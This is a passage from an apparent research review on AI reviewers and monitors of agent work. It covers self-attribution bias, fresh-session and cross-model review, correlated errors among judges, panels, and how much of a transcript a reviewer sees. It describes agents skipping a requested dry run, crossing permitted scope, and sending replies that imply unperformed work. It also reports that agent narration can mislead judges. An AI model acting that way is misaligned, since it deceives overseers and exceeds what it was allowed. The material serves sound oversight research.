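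In the second round, reviewers found between 59% and 62% of the planted errors, up from 53%, but false alarms rose from 5.2 per artifact to between 8.5 and 9.7. Song suggests that a reviewer asked for new findings will produce some even when few real errors remain. Reviewers who saw the questions and answers also drifted into criticising the answers instead of the artifact.

Part of the fall in F1 comes from the scoring, which counts a second report of the same error as a mistake. Without that penalty, the average counts give an F1 of about 0.41 for one round and 0.35 to 0.37 for two, so one round is still ahead, but by less. If missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm, the extra recall could still justify the second round.

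The first study's one robust finding came from comparing one review in a fresh session with a second review in the old one. In these results, a second round lowered F1 even when every session was fresh, so some of the old session's deficit may come from reviewing twice rather than from the shared context.

Song got the best score, 0.393, by running three fresh reviews in parallel and keeping only the findings that at least two of them reported. This is slightly better than 0.376 but takes three times the work.

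### Commitment, long contexts and agreeableness

One explanation for the bias is commitment, the tendency of a model's later text to stay consistent with an action it has already produced. This fits the finding that the bias is strongest when the model really did produce the action. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found a similar effect on moral questions. Models adopted a position they did not favour more often when it was presented as their own past judgment than when it was presented as another AI's. The difference was 31 to 74 percentage points in older models and 5 to 27 in five newer ones, with GPT-5.4 the lowest. If commitment also causes self-attribution bias, that bias may be shrinking too, but nobody has shown this for reviews of code or agent actions.

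"Commitment" is more a description of the pattern than an explanation of it. The blind spot could come from training data with few examples of an assistant retracting its own words, which would give a model little chance to learn to do so. Repetition could be another cause. A commenter on Khullar and colleagues' post asked how much of the effect comes from the model seeing the action twice, and how much from the work that led up to it. Repetition also complicates Chen and colleagues' results, because their relabelled versions added a second copy of the wrong step. In a further test with one model, marking off the copy with brackets or a tag alone produced part of the gain, and giving it an outside role added more.

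A fresh session could also have an advantage after a long job because its context is shorter. Models use information less reliably as their input grows, and Song estimates that a working session often holds more than 50,000 tokens, compared with about 5,000 for a review of the finished artifact. Context length cannot explain the results of Khullar and colleagues, who used short conversations, or those of Chen and colleagues, whose models rejected more errors after the prompt got longer.

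The advantage of a shorter text also depends on what the new session reviews. It reads much less than the agent did if it reviews only the finished patch, but the same hundreds of tool calls if it reviews the transcript. If a self-review overlooks the request for a dry run because it lies 40,000 tokens back, a fresh session with the whole transcript could overlook it for the same reason. Results from artifact review, such as Song's, therefore can't be assumed to hold for transcripts, where the only certain difference from self-review is the model's change of role from agent to outside reviewer.

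Agreeableness, the tendency of models to go along with the user, is the weakest of the three explanations for these results. In a new context, the action appears in the user's message, so an agreeable model should be more lenient there, but Khullar and colleagues found that models were less lenient. Agreeableness could still matter in a long session where the user has praised the plan several times, but none of these experiments tested that.

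### What a new session costs

A new session has to process the transcript again from the beginning because the old text is now laid out differently. For a run of 50,000 tokens, that means 50,000 tokens of fresh input, compared with a few dozen for a follow-up question in the old session. Reviewing only the finished artifact avoids most of this, and Song points out that it can cost less than continuing the old session.

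The other drawback is that a fresh reviewer can lack background. If it sees only the deletion command, it cannot know that the company asked for a dry run. In Song's first study, single self-reviews found 18% of the errors about whether the work suited its intended environment, while the fresh session found 13%. Song did not test whether chance could explain that difference. Adding the original request did not seem to help, since the subagent that received it found only 9%.

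A reviewer given the full transcript still sees the instructions and mainly lacks the agent's hidden reasoning. Whether to also show it the agent's explanations is a separate choice.

In the code experiments, agents answering the follow-up question were most lenient towards failing patches. If a developer tried to save money by asking every agent that question and opening a new session only when the answer raised concerns, the cases that most need a second review would therefore tend not to get one.

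## Does a different model catch what the same model misses?

A new session of the agent's model may judge the deletion less leniently, but it still has the agent's gaps in knowledge, which a different model may not share.

A different model catches some of the faults that the same model misses, but fewer than one would expect from their separate origins, because models from different companies are often wrong about the same cases. In the few direct comparisons, the reviewer's ability seems to have mattered at least as much as its difference from the agent. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from question answering, and very little comes from agent transcripts.

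### The chance that both reviewers miss a fault

Suppose one reviewer misses a share m₁ of faulty runs and another misses a share m₂. The chance that both miss a randomly chosen faulty run is

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

The product m₁m₂ is the chance that both reviewers miss a run if their misses are unrelated. The correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same runs. Multiplying ρ by the square root converts the correlation back into a probability. The square root is the product of the two reviewers' standard deviations. Each standard deviation, √(m(1 − m)), measures how much a reviewer's result varies between a miss and a catch. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation, so it holds for any two reviewers.

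Suppose the agent's model misses 30% of faulty runs in a fresh context, and a second fresh pass also misses 30%. The two passes tend to miss the same runs, with ρ = 0.7. The chance that both miss is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.09 + 0.147 = 0.237

The second pass therefore lowers the miss rate from 30% to 23.7%. Now replace it with a weaker model that misses 50% of faulty runs but has less in common with the agent's model, so that ρ = 0.1:

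0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.15 + 0.023 = 0.173

The miss rate falls to 17.3%, even though the weaker model is a worse reviewer on its own. If the correlation stayed this low, the weaker model could miss up to about 72% of faulty runs and still leave fewer joint misses than the second pass.

If some harm leaves no trace in the transcript, every reviewer misses it, so no choice of model can bring the correlation between reviewers' misses (ρ) down to zero. For example, if 20% of harmful runs leave no trace and two reviewers each independently miss 30% of the rest, their misses have a correlation of about 0.32.

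These calculations assume that the developer flags a run whenever either reviewer flags it, which also adds false alarms. If the reviewers flag shares f₁ and f₂ of clean runs, then

P(false alarm) = f₁ + f₂ − P(both flag a clean run)

The formula for the last term is the same as the one for joint misses, with f in place of m. Suppose the agent's model flags 10% of clean runs, the weaker model flags 20%, and the correlations are the same as before.

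| | One review | Two passes of the agent's model | Agent's model plus the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs missed | 30% | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Clean runs flagged | 10% | 12.7% | 26.8% |

With 40 faulty runs and 160 clean ones, the mixed pair catches two or three more faulty runs than the two passes but raises about 23 more false alarms. Reviewers with low correlation on both kinds of run catch different faults but also raise different false alarms. If the developer flagged a run only when both reviewers objected, the mixed pair's false alarm rate would fall to about 3%, but its miss rate would rise to about 63%.

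### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on three datasets. The largest has 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, from Hugging Face's leaderboard. The second has 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For the third, 20 models rated how well the résumé fit the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

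When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm after adjusting for the other features. More accurate models also agreed more on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. According to the Helm regression, two models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points, slightly less than coming from the same company.

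Models sold by different companies may also be the same underlying model. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Shared errors distort the scores models give each other. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the answer key for all the others. Such a judge marks a wrong answer as right if its own answer is the same. Models less accurate than the judge therefore got inflated scores, especially if they came from the same company, while more accurate models got scores that were too low. The judges did not read the models' reasoning, so a reviewer with a transcript might notice errors they could not.

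The 60% figure can't be used as ρ in the formula because it measures how often the two models chose the same wrong option, counting only questions that both got wrong. A reviewer that can only call a run faulty or clean has one way to be wrong about it, so ρ has to measure whether two reviewers are wrong about the same runs.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity measure called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement) that takes account of both. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so CAPA measures how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce. The calculation has three steps:

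observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o)

chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to answer option o, and the sum runs over all k options for a question. The models' average probabilities for the correct answer are a₁ and a₂. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is 0 for such a pair and rises towards 1 as the models make more of the same mistakes.

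Suppose two models each get 60% of four-option questions right and always give a single answer with full confidence. Their chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 0.41. If they give the same answer to 70% of the questions, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.49.

Goel and colleagues then tested whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Their scores correlated with CAPA similarity at 0.84 on average. Part of this correlation was due to accuracy, since more accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble the judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored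 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama 51%.

They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions explained little of this rise. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

### Newer models and agent transcripts

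The same pattern appears in models from 2026. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses and compared their choices with a benchmark's labels. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If each judge is wrong 8% of the time, that correlation implies that when one is wrong, another would also be wrong about 60% of the time.

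Choosing a model from another company made almost no difference. Across six leading models, three of them versions of Google's Gemini, the average correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one.

Wrong labels could explain part of the high correlation among leading models' errors. If a benchmark labels the worse response as better, every accurate judge will appear to be wrong on that pair. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among the open-weight judges. But leading models make few errors of their own, so even a handful of wrong labels could greatly affect their correlation.

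Other work suggests that the problem extends beyond multiple-choice tests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another kind of automated judge when both scored work against written criteria, and moving to each vendor's higher tier did not remove them. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that more capable models made more similar decisions as trading agents, though it did not test them as reviewers.

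Evidence from reviews of agent runs is scarce and mixed. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) had four models judge customer-service conversations in which a Claude agent or GPT-4o handled airline and retail requests. Claude Opus 5.5 was more lenient towards the Claude agent's failures, and GPT-6 Sol favoured GPT-4o. But GPT-5 mini, also from OpenAI, was harder on GPT-4o. Because the study compared only two agents, these effects could also reflect differences in the agents' ability.

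*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) asked judges to find the step where an agent's run went wrong, or to answer that it contained no mistake. GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer as GPT-5.5 on 24 of 57 runs but matched GPT-6.1 Sol on only 14. Agreement depended more on whether a judge tended to pick an early or a late step than on its model family.

On a second set of runs, two GPT-6 judges each answered "no mistake" for only one of 60 failed runs, while GPT-5.5 did so for six and OpenAI's o3 for 15. But the GPT-6 judges also flagged all ten successful runs, while the two older models flagged three each. Ten runs is a small sample, but the result shows how a newer judge can seem better at finding mistakes than an older one partly because it flags runs more readily.

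These studies provide little evidence about ρ for faults in agent transcripts. A developer would have to measure it by giving both reviewers the same faulty runs and counting how many they both miss.

### A stronger reviewer or a more different one

A developer may have to choose between a strong reviewer from the agent's own family and a weaker one from elsewhere.

The argument for using a strong reviewer is that many faults are hard to detect, and a model that cannot detect them does not help, even if it is very different from the model under review. Weak reviewers also disagree with strong ones for poor reasons. In tests on short programs, *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that a monitor's skill mattered more than its lineage, and that mixing lineages did not improve detection among monitors of similar skill.

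The case for a different reviewer is that a stronger model from the same family may share the agent's mistaken beliefs and defend them well. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, Sudoku and general knowledge. Models judged whether answers were right when the answers came from themselves, from their own family or from other families. The benefit was

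gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If a model solves 60% of problems correctly, and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from a checker in the same family, and most from a checker in another family. When acting as checkers, models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

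Some of this may be because a strong model's wrong answers tend to be on hard problems, where any checker would struggle. There is also less to gain when most answers are already right. Lu and colleagues suggest another reason, that strong models already check their work as they go. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" appeared in 96% of the outputs of Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families.

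In trusted monitoring, another reason to use a separate model is that it is less likely to share any deceptive intent the agent has.

Hossain and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of the trade-off if we assume that a person correctly settles every disagreement between two judges, so that only the judges' shared errors remain. For every 1,000 pairs, two leading models would disagree on about 65 and both be wrong on about 48. A leading model and a small open-weight model that is right only 66% of the time would disagree on about 350 and both be wrong on about 36. Using the small model would therefore prevent roughly a dozen more errors but require nearly 300 more checks by a person. The extra checks could be worthwhile for irreversible deletions, but hardly for routine edits.

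### Direct comparisons on code and documents

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review their own and each other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run the code. It had to return either the draft or a corrected version, which was then run against hidden tests. The table shows the share that passed.

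| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |

Claude was the better reviewer for both writers, so using a different model as the reviewer was not what mattered most. Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing drafts, while GPT-5.5 repaired 21. Each reviewer repaired three of Claude's ten failing drafts.

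GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working programs. In one case, it replaced a correct method with one that failed. The prompt always asked for a finished program, so GPT-5.5 could break working code when it mistakenly saw a problem. A reviewer that only flags problems would have raised a false alarm but left the code unchanged. Xiang and colleagues suggest first asking the reviewer whether the draft needs any change.

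Even the successful pairing, GPT-5.5 with Claude's review, passed slightly fewer tests than Claude alone and cost about twice as much.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 from the fresh-context experiments. The new reviewers were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

As a single reviewer, GPT-5.4 had an F1 of about 32%, compared with 28.6% for a fresh session of Claude, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude, scoring 24–27% depending on whether it received the original request.

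One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%), while two Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). The gain of 14 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006 after correction for multiple tests), but it may not have come from mixing models, because the GPT-5.4 review alone found as many errors as the two Claude reviews combined.

A fairer test of whether a different model helps is to compare the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of six errors could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Mixing models may still help a little, but we would need a larger experiment to show it.

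Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65, so the formula gives a correlation (ρ) of about 0.31 for the mixed pair. If the misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54. A different model therefore caught some of the errors Claude missed, but fewer than an independent reviewer with the same miss rate would have.

Which reviewer did best also depended on the kind of work. Claude had the highest F1 on code, but all three other models beat it on documents. Song did not test these differences for significance. Perhaps a model reviews its own code more accurately because the conventions are familiar, but misses gaps in its own explanations.

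A different model can also introduce errors through gaps in its own knowledge, which seemed to cause about 9% of the other models' false alarms. Usually, the reviewer wrongly flagged a tool or feature mentioned in the text as nonexistent. This could be a particular problem when the agent's model is newer than its reviewer. The 9% estimate comes from a keyword search that nobody checked by hand.

The comparison also shares some weaknesses with the earlier experiments because it reuses their unverified Claude reviews. In the run behind the 56.7% result, 20 of the 30 Claude reviews were in English, which may again have lowered Claude's score. GPT-5.4 ran inside Codex, which can read files in its working folder, and Song had no record of which folder that was. None of GPT-5.4's findings mentioned the answer files, but it may still have read them.

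### Panels of several models

In principle, a large panel could cancel out the mistakes of its members. How well this works depends on the average correlation between their errors, written ρ̄. A common measure of a panel's independence is its effective size:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ̄)

A panel of n judges has an effective size of n if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. As the panel grows, its effective size approaches 1/ρ̄, where ρ̄ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. At an average correlation of 0.4, even a hundred judges are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

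In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

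When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. However, the correct answers in this test were the majority choices of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

Earlier work from 2024 found that panels of small, varied models could beat a single large judge. Kohli attributes the difference to what the panel is compared with, since a panel can beat its average member without beating its best one. A developer with labelled examples can find the best model and use it alone, but without them, using a panel at least avoids relying on a single bad model.

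Mixing strong and weak models increases a panel's effective size more reliably than its accuracy. Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, which doubled the effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. On general preference pairs, the majority vote of this panel was right 91.5% of the time, while a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%. On safety pairs, the larger panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%, a difference of ten pairs out of 300. The leading models had a much smaller advantage over the small ones on those pairs, so the extra votes diluted the result less.

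More copies of one model add even less. Hossain and colleagues trained the same small model twice with different random seeds. The two versions' errors correlated at 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second version raised the panel's effective size by only 0.11.

The voting rule can matter as much as which judges are on the panel. In the customer-service conversations, the four judges split two to two 27% of the time. When a tie counted as a failure, *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found no sign that the panel treated the two agents differently. When a tie counted as a success, the panel exaggerated the difference between the agents on retail requests by 8.3 percentage points. The judges' biases partly cancelled out because they happened to point in opposite directions, which would not happen on a panel whose members all favoured the same agent.

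Most panels give every judge the same text, but *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) describes one in which each judge checks the action against a different record, such as an invoice or the company's own file on the supplier.

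## How much of the transcript should the reviewer see, and what should it be asked?

Whichever model reviews the deletion of the 412 accounts, the developer must still decide what to put in its prompt. The prompt could include only the request and the agent's closing message, those plus the tool calls, or the whole transcript, including the agent's explanation of why it skipped the dry run. It could ask whether the job succeeded or whether each step followed the instructions.

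The experiments favour giving the reviewer the request and the agent's steps, and asking it to check every step. They are less clear on whether the reviewer should also see the agent's narration, which can reveal what the agent intended but can also make the reviewer more willing to accept bad work.

### A support desk with known faults

Mohammadi built a simulated support desk for refund requests, where a script plays the agent. The script verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy and checks whether the order is eligible. It then refunds the authorised amount or passes the case to a person, and replies to the customer.

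The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six fault types. Each faulty run is a copy of a clean run with one edit. A program replays the edited steps, so the tool outputs always match what the agent did.

| Fault | What the agent does | Does the reply change? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the refund policy | No |
| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist | No |
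| Skipped check | Refunds the order without checking eligibility | No |
| Ignored result | Refunds a different amount from the one authorised | No |
| Early stop | Stops before acting and promises to get back to the customer | Yes |
| Unsupported promise | Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes |

The payment tool issues a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility, so a run that skips the check can still end in the right refund.

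### Paired discrimination

The first reviewer was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model. It was given only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and was asked whether the reply resolved the request. On the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, its recall was between 34% and 76%.

It could not have detected any of these faults, because it received exactly the same text for each faulty run as for the clean original. It flagged the originals just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends reporting a different measure:

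paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

A reviewer scores +1 if it flags every faulty run and no originals, and 0 if it flags everything. The reply-only reviewer scored 0 on these four types. The measure is like recall minus the false-alarm rate, except that it compares each faulty run with its own original, so differences between the requests in the faulty and clean runs can't affect it.

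The requests did differ here. The reply-only reviewer flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. Its recall was 74% on skipped checks and 76% on ignored results, which occur only in runs that end in a refund. Its recall was 34% on each of the other two fault types, which occur with every kind of request. All these faults were invisible to the reviewer, and it seemed twice as good at detecting the first two types only because Mohammadi had put them in refund runs, which it usually flagged even when they were clean.

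Separating serious faults from minor ones did not solve the problem. Recall was 84% on faults that led to a wrong outcome, such as a wrong refund, and 45% on the rest. Paired discrimination was only +0.39 and +0.05, respectively, and all of it came from the two fault types that change the reply.

Recall was also unstable. Mohammadi later ran the same model and prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, and recall on the four invisible types fell to between 20% and 26%. Paired discrimination was zero both times.

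### The view and the question

A second reviewer used the same 14B model but saw every step and was told to check each one against the procedure. It flagged all 200 faults of the four types and none of the 100 clean runs.

A hundred clean runs are too few to show that false alarms would be rare in practice. The true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of a company's runs were faulty, only 55% of the runs the reviewer flagged would actually be faulty.

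The second reviewer saw more than the first, but it was also asked a different question. To separate the effects of these two differences, Mohammadi tested all four combinations, this time with 141 clean runs so that every faulty run had its clean original. The last two columns give paired discrimination.

| What the reviewer saw | Its task | Clean runs flagged | Faults that leave the reply unchanged | Faults that change the reply |
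|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 23% | 0 | +0.46 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | +0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | +0.69 | +0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | +1.00 | +0.53 |

When the reviewer couldn't see the steps, neither instruction helped it catch faults that leave the reply unchanged. This is expected, since nothing it read showed those faults. When it could see the steps, even a reviewer told to judge only the reply flagged all 100 refunds made without a check or for the wrong amount. But it flagged only 32 of the 50 invented arguments and 6 of the 50 wrong tools. The instruction to check each step mattered for these two types of fault, which don't change what the customer receives.

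A reviewer asked only whether the agent deleted the test accounts might similarly overlook the missing dry run.

### What checking each step did not fix

The step-checking reviewer was poor at spotting unsupported promises, although its prompt included a rule that replies may assert only what the tool outputs support. Mohammadi tested it with four invented promises. The reviewer flagged one, an apology with a €10 voucher, all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. In one run, the reply mentioned cancelling a subscription that appeared nowhere else. The reviewer went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and gave its verdict 92% confidence.

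In at least 11 of its 41 misses, the reviewer mentioned the invented promise in its explanation and accepted it. A separate prompt that only compares the reply with the tool outputs might do better, but Mohammadi did not test one.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs with the same step-checking prompt, including every clean one. Its recall was 99% and its F1 was 0.85, but its paired discrimination was about zero. It still often identified the right step in the faulty runs.

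Taking a majority vote among three answers from the 14B model tripled the time without a measurable gain. The vote missed 42 of the 50 unsupported promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases none of the three answers had flagged the run.

Some faults could be caught without a language model. A program with eight fixed rules caught every invented argument, skipped check, ignored result and early stop, with no false alarms on the scripted runs. It missed every wrong tool and unsupported promise. A ninth rule requiring the exact order of steps caught the wrong tools, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that had passed the other rules.

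These real runs also show that the main result might carry over poorly. Mohammadi had the 14B model handle 60 requests itself. The rules and a check of the outcome identified 13 faulty runs, all early stops. The step-checking reviewer flagged only 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of the 50 scripted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then sent a reply that read as if it had dealt with the request, which never happened in the scripted faults.

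The reviewer that sees only the reply would score zero on average with any model. The perfect score for checking each step is much less general, because it comes from one small model reviewing runs with a single planted fault in one simulated support desk.

### Incomplete copies of the transcript

A reviewer can also never see steps that the developer meant to include. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined a program that turned recorded runs into text for judges. The program left out every tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps under review looked blank. Its automatic checks still passed, partly because they confirmed only that the text had not changed since the program wrote it.

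The problem was not obvious from the judges' answers. Each judge saw every step twice, and a flag counted only if both answers agreed. Claude Opus 5 declined to judge each blank step at least once. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of the 26 faulty blank steps and 22 of the 27 correct ones.

Xia and colleagues then restored the missing calls and showed the judges the same 60 steps. Luna flagged 20 of the 30 faulty steps, down from 22, and 7 of the 30 correct steps, down from 23. Recall alone would have made the transcripts with missing calls look slightly better, even with a model released years after the ones Mohammadi used.

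The missing calls also made the text after the faulty step seem more useful to a reviewer than it is when the calls are included. Without the calls, Opus 5 flagged 2 of the 30 when it saw the run only up to the faulty step, and 17 when it saw the whole run. With the calls restored, it flagged 20 and 22, so the later text had mostly made up for the missing calls.

Other programs shorten transcripts deliberately. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) tested three ways of hiding detail in runs from four benchmarks: merging several small steps into one, showing only the result of work the agent had delegated, and replacing the early history with a marker. Seven models judged the full and shortened versions.

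When Sheshanarayana and Goli merged steps or hid delegated work, about 31% of previously correct verdicts became wrong or unusable. When they removed early history, about 20% did. Restoring the detail recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. These figures overstate the net loss of accuracy because they leave out any verdicts that were wrong on the full text but right on the shorter one.

The prompt affected how the models failed. When detail was missing, models asked for an immediate verdict mostly gave wrong ones, while those that first had to list their evidence and decide whether it was sufficient more often declined to answer. Declining can make the totals look worse. On one benchmark, merging steps eliminated 18% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's correct verdicts when it answered immediately and 33% when it listed evidence first. But a reviewer that declines at least alerts the developer that the full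 record is needed.

### ScopeJudge's five options

*ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how showing a reviewer more of the transcript affects accuracy and cost. It studied agents that attack computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses. The user's request sets the limits, such as which machines the agent may touch, and the reviewer allows or rejects each tool call before it runs.

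The data are 4,897 tool calls from 100 runs, on tasks where the easiest route to the goal crosses one of the limits. Five professional penetration testers labelled every call, and a majority judged 7.7% to be violations. Caldwell and colleagues scored each tester against the majority of the others and found an average F1 of 0.78.

Every judge saw the proposed call and a general policy that did not include the task's limits. The five options differ in what else the judge saw. The table gives results for GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that had the highest F1 of any judge, and Claude Opus 4.8, the best proprietary judge. Costs are per 1,000 calls reviewed.

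| What else the judge saw | GLM-5.2 recall | GLM-5.2 precision | GLM-5.2 cost | Opus 4.8 recall | Opus 4.8 precision | Opus 4.8 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | $0.79 | 2% | 55% | $6.79 |
| The request | 79% | 40% | $1.38 | 94% | 39% | $4.20 |
| The request and earlier calls | 87% | 50% | $3.22 | 86% | 45% | $9.76 |
| The same, plus summaries of outputs | 86% | 51% | $4.81 | 86% | 45% | $16.56 |
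| The full transcript, with narration | 86% | 53% | $6.01 | 84% | 46% | $17.64 |

Showing the judges the original request made by far the largest difference. Seven of the eight judges allowed nearly everything when they didn't see it, and recall ranged from 60% to 94% when they did. In Song's test on finished code and documents, adding the request did not seem to help the reviewer, but the planted errors in that test were mostly visible in the work itself. Here, the rule the agent might break appears only in the request.

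Showing the judge earlier calls improved both recall and precision for GLM-5.2 but made Opus 4.8 more lenient. With the full transcript instead of the request alone, Opus 4.8 would raise about 200 fewer false alarms over the whole dataset but miss nearly 40 more violations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall fell more sharply, from 81% to 43%, when it was also shown the earlier calls. Perhaps a violation looks more ordinary after a series of similar steps. Four of the eight judges had their highest F1 with only the request.

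Caldwell and colleagues suggest showing GLM-5.2 the request and earlier calls where cost matters, and showing Opus 4.8 the request alone where a missed violation would be unacceptable. They ran each combination only once, so differences of a point or two mean little. They also did not test agents that try to deceive the judge, or websites that plant misleading text in the tool outputs. Either could make it less safe than it appears to show the judge more of the transcript.

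### Approving several actions at once

A judge that approves actions in advance can review them one at a time or in batches. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) tested both approaches with pairs of action plans that differ in one step, such as whether the agent cancels the right customer's order or someone else's. The judge saw the last one, two, three, five or eight actions of each plan.

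Judges caught more errors when they saw more actions at once, but mainly because they rejected more plans overall, including clean ones. On retail tasks, Llama 3.3 70B rejected 80% of faulty plans and 19% of clean ones when it saw two actions, and 97% and 94% when it saw eight. Claude Opus 4.8 separated faulty plans from clean ones almost perfectly when it saw one action, but rejected every plan when it saw eight. All six judges did best with one or two actions.

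The main problem was that the judge could not see the actions' outputs, because none of the actions in a batch had run yet. The length of the batch mattered less. When Han and colleagues put the outputs back into the eight-action batches, the gap between Llama's two rejection rates rose from about 4 percentage points to 49. The gap had been 60 points with two actions.

Tool outputs therefore mattered much more here than in ScopeJudge, where summaries of them added little. This may be because the rules differ. A judge can often determine from the request and a command that a machine is off limits, but it may need the result of an earlier lookup to identify whose order the agent is cancelling.

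### Whether to show the agent's narration

An agent's narration can reveal its intent. If the agent wrote that a dry run would take too long, the reviewer knows the agent skipped it deliberately. Mohammadi cites 2025 research in which monitors that read a model's reasoning far outperformed those that saw only its actions and outputs.

Narration can also explain a legitimate step that looks wrong. For example, the agent might point out that the user withdrew the request for a dry run in a later message, and the reviewer can then find that message.

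*Gaming the Judge* (2026), a study of web agents, found that an agent's narration alone can lead judges to mark a failed run as successful, even when they are shown its actions. Warning judges not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced these errors but did not eliminate them, and judges that were harder to mislead often recognised fewer of the successful runs.

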